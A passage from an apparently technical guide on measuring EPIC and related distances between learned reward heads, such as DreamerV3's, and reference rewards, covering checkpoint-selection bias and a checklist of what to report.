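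On new recordings of a furniture-assembly task, REDS had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from subtask labels, the kind of target it had trained on. On four simulated tasks, its distance from the benchmark's hand-written rewards was 0.47 to 0.54. The tasks also differ, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap, but a distance from the training target cannot replace a distance from another reward. On one of the four simulated tasks, pushing an object, DreamerV3 agents did better with REDS than with the hand-written reward, despite a distance of 0.54. These distances are for the external reward that REDS supplies, not DreamerV3's own reward head.

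Choosing a checkpoint by its distance causes a milder form of the same problem. If 20 checkpoints all have a true distance of 0.10 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the smallest measured value will be about 0.08 on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on a fresh set of transitions removes this bias. If the distance was part of the training loss, the final check should also use a different coverage distribution and the return of a newly trained policy, and preferably a different distance.

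### What to report

A report of the measurement should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

1. The agent's checkpoint, the inputs of its reward head, any output transform, and whether the latents were encoded or imagined.
2. The distance and its scale, the discount, and the settings of the canonical form: D_S and D_A for EPIC, the actions and transition model for DARD, or the policy and value-fitting method for STARC.
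3. Each coverage distribution, with the number of transitions and episodes, the share of rewarded transitions and the kinds of state that are missing.
4. The results of the controls, the raw Pearson distance, and the floor set by merged states.
5. The spread over repeated runs, and whether those runs changed the sample, the trained head or the whole pipeline.
6. The kinds of transition that contribute most to the distance.
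7. The environment returns of policies trained on the head and on the environment reward, with the number of seeds and the dynamics used.
8. Any use of the distance, or of the test transitions, in training the head or choosing the checkpoint.
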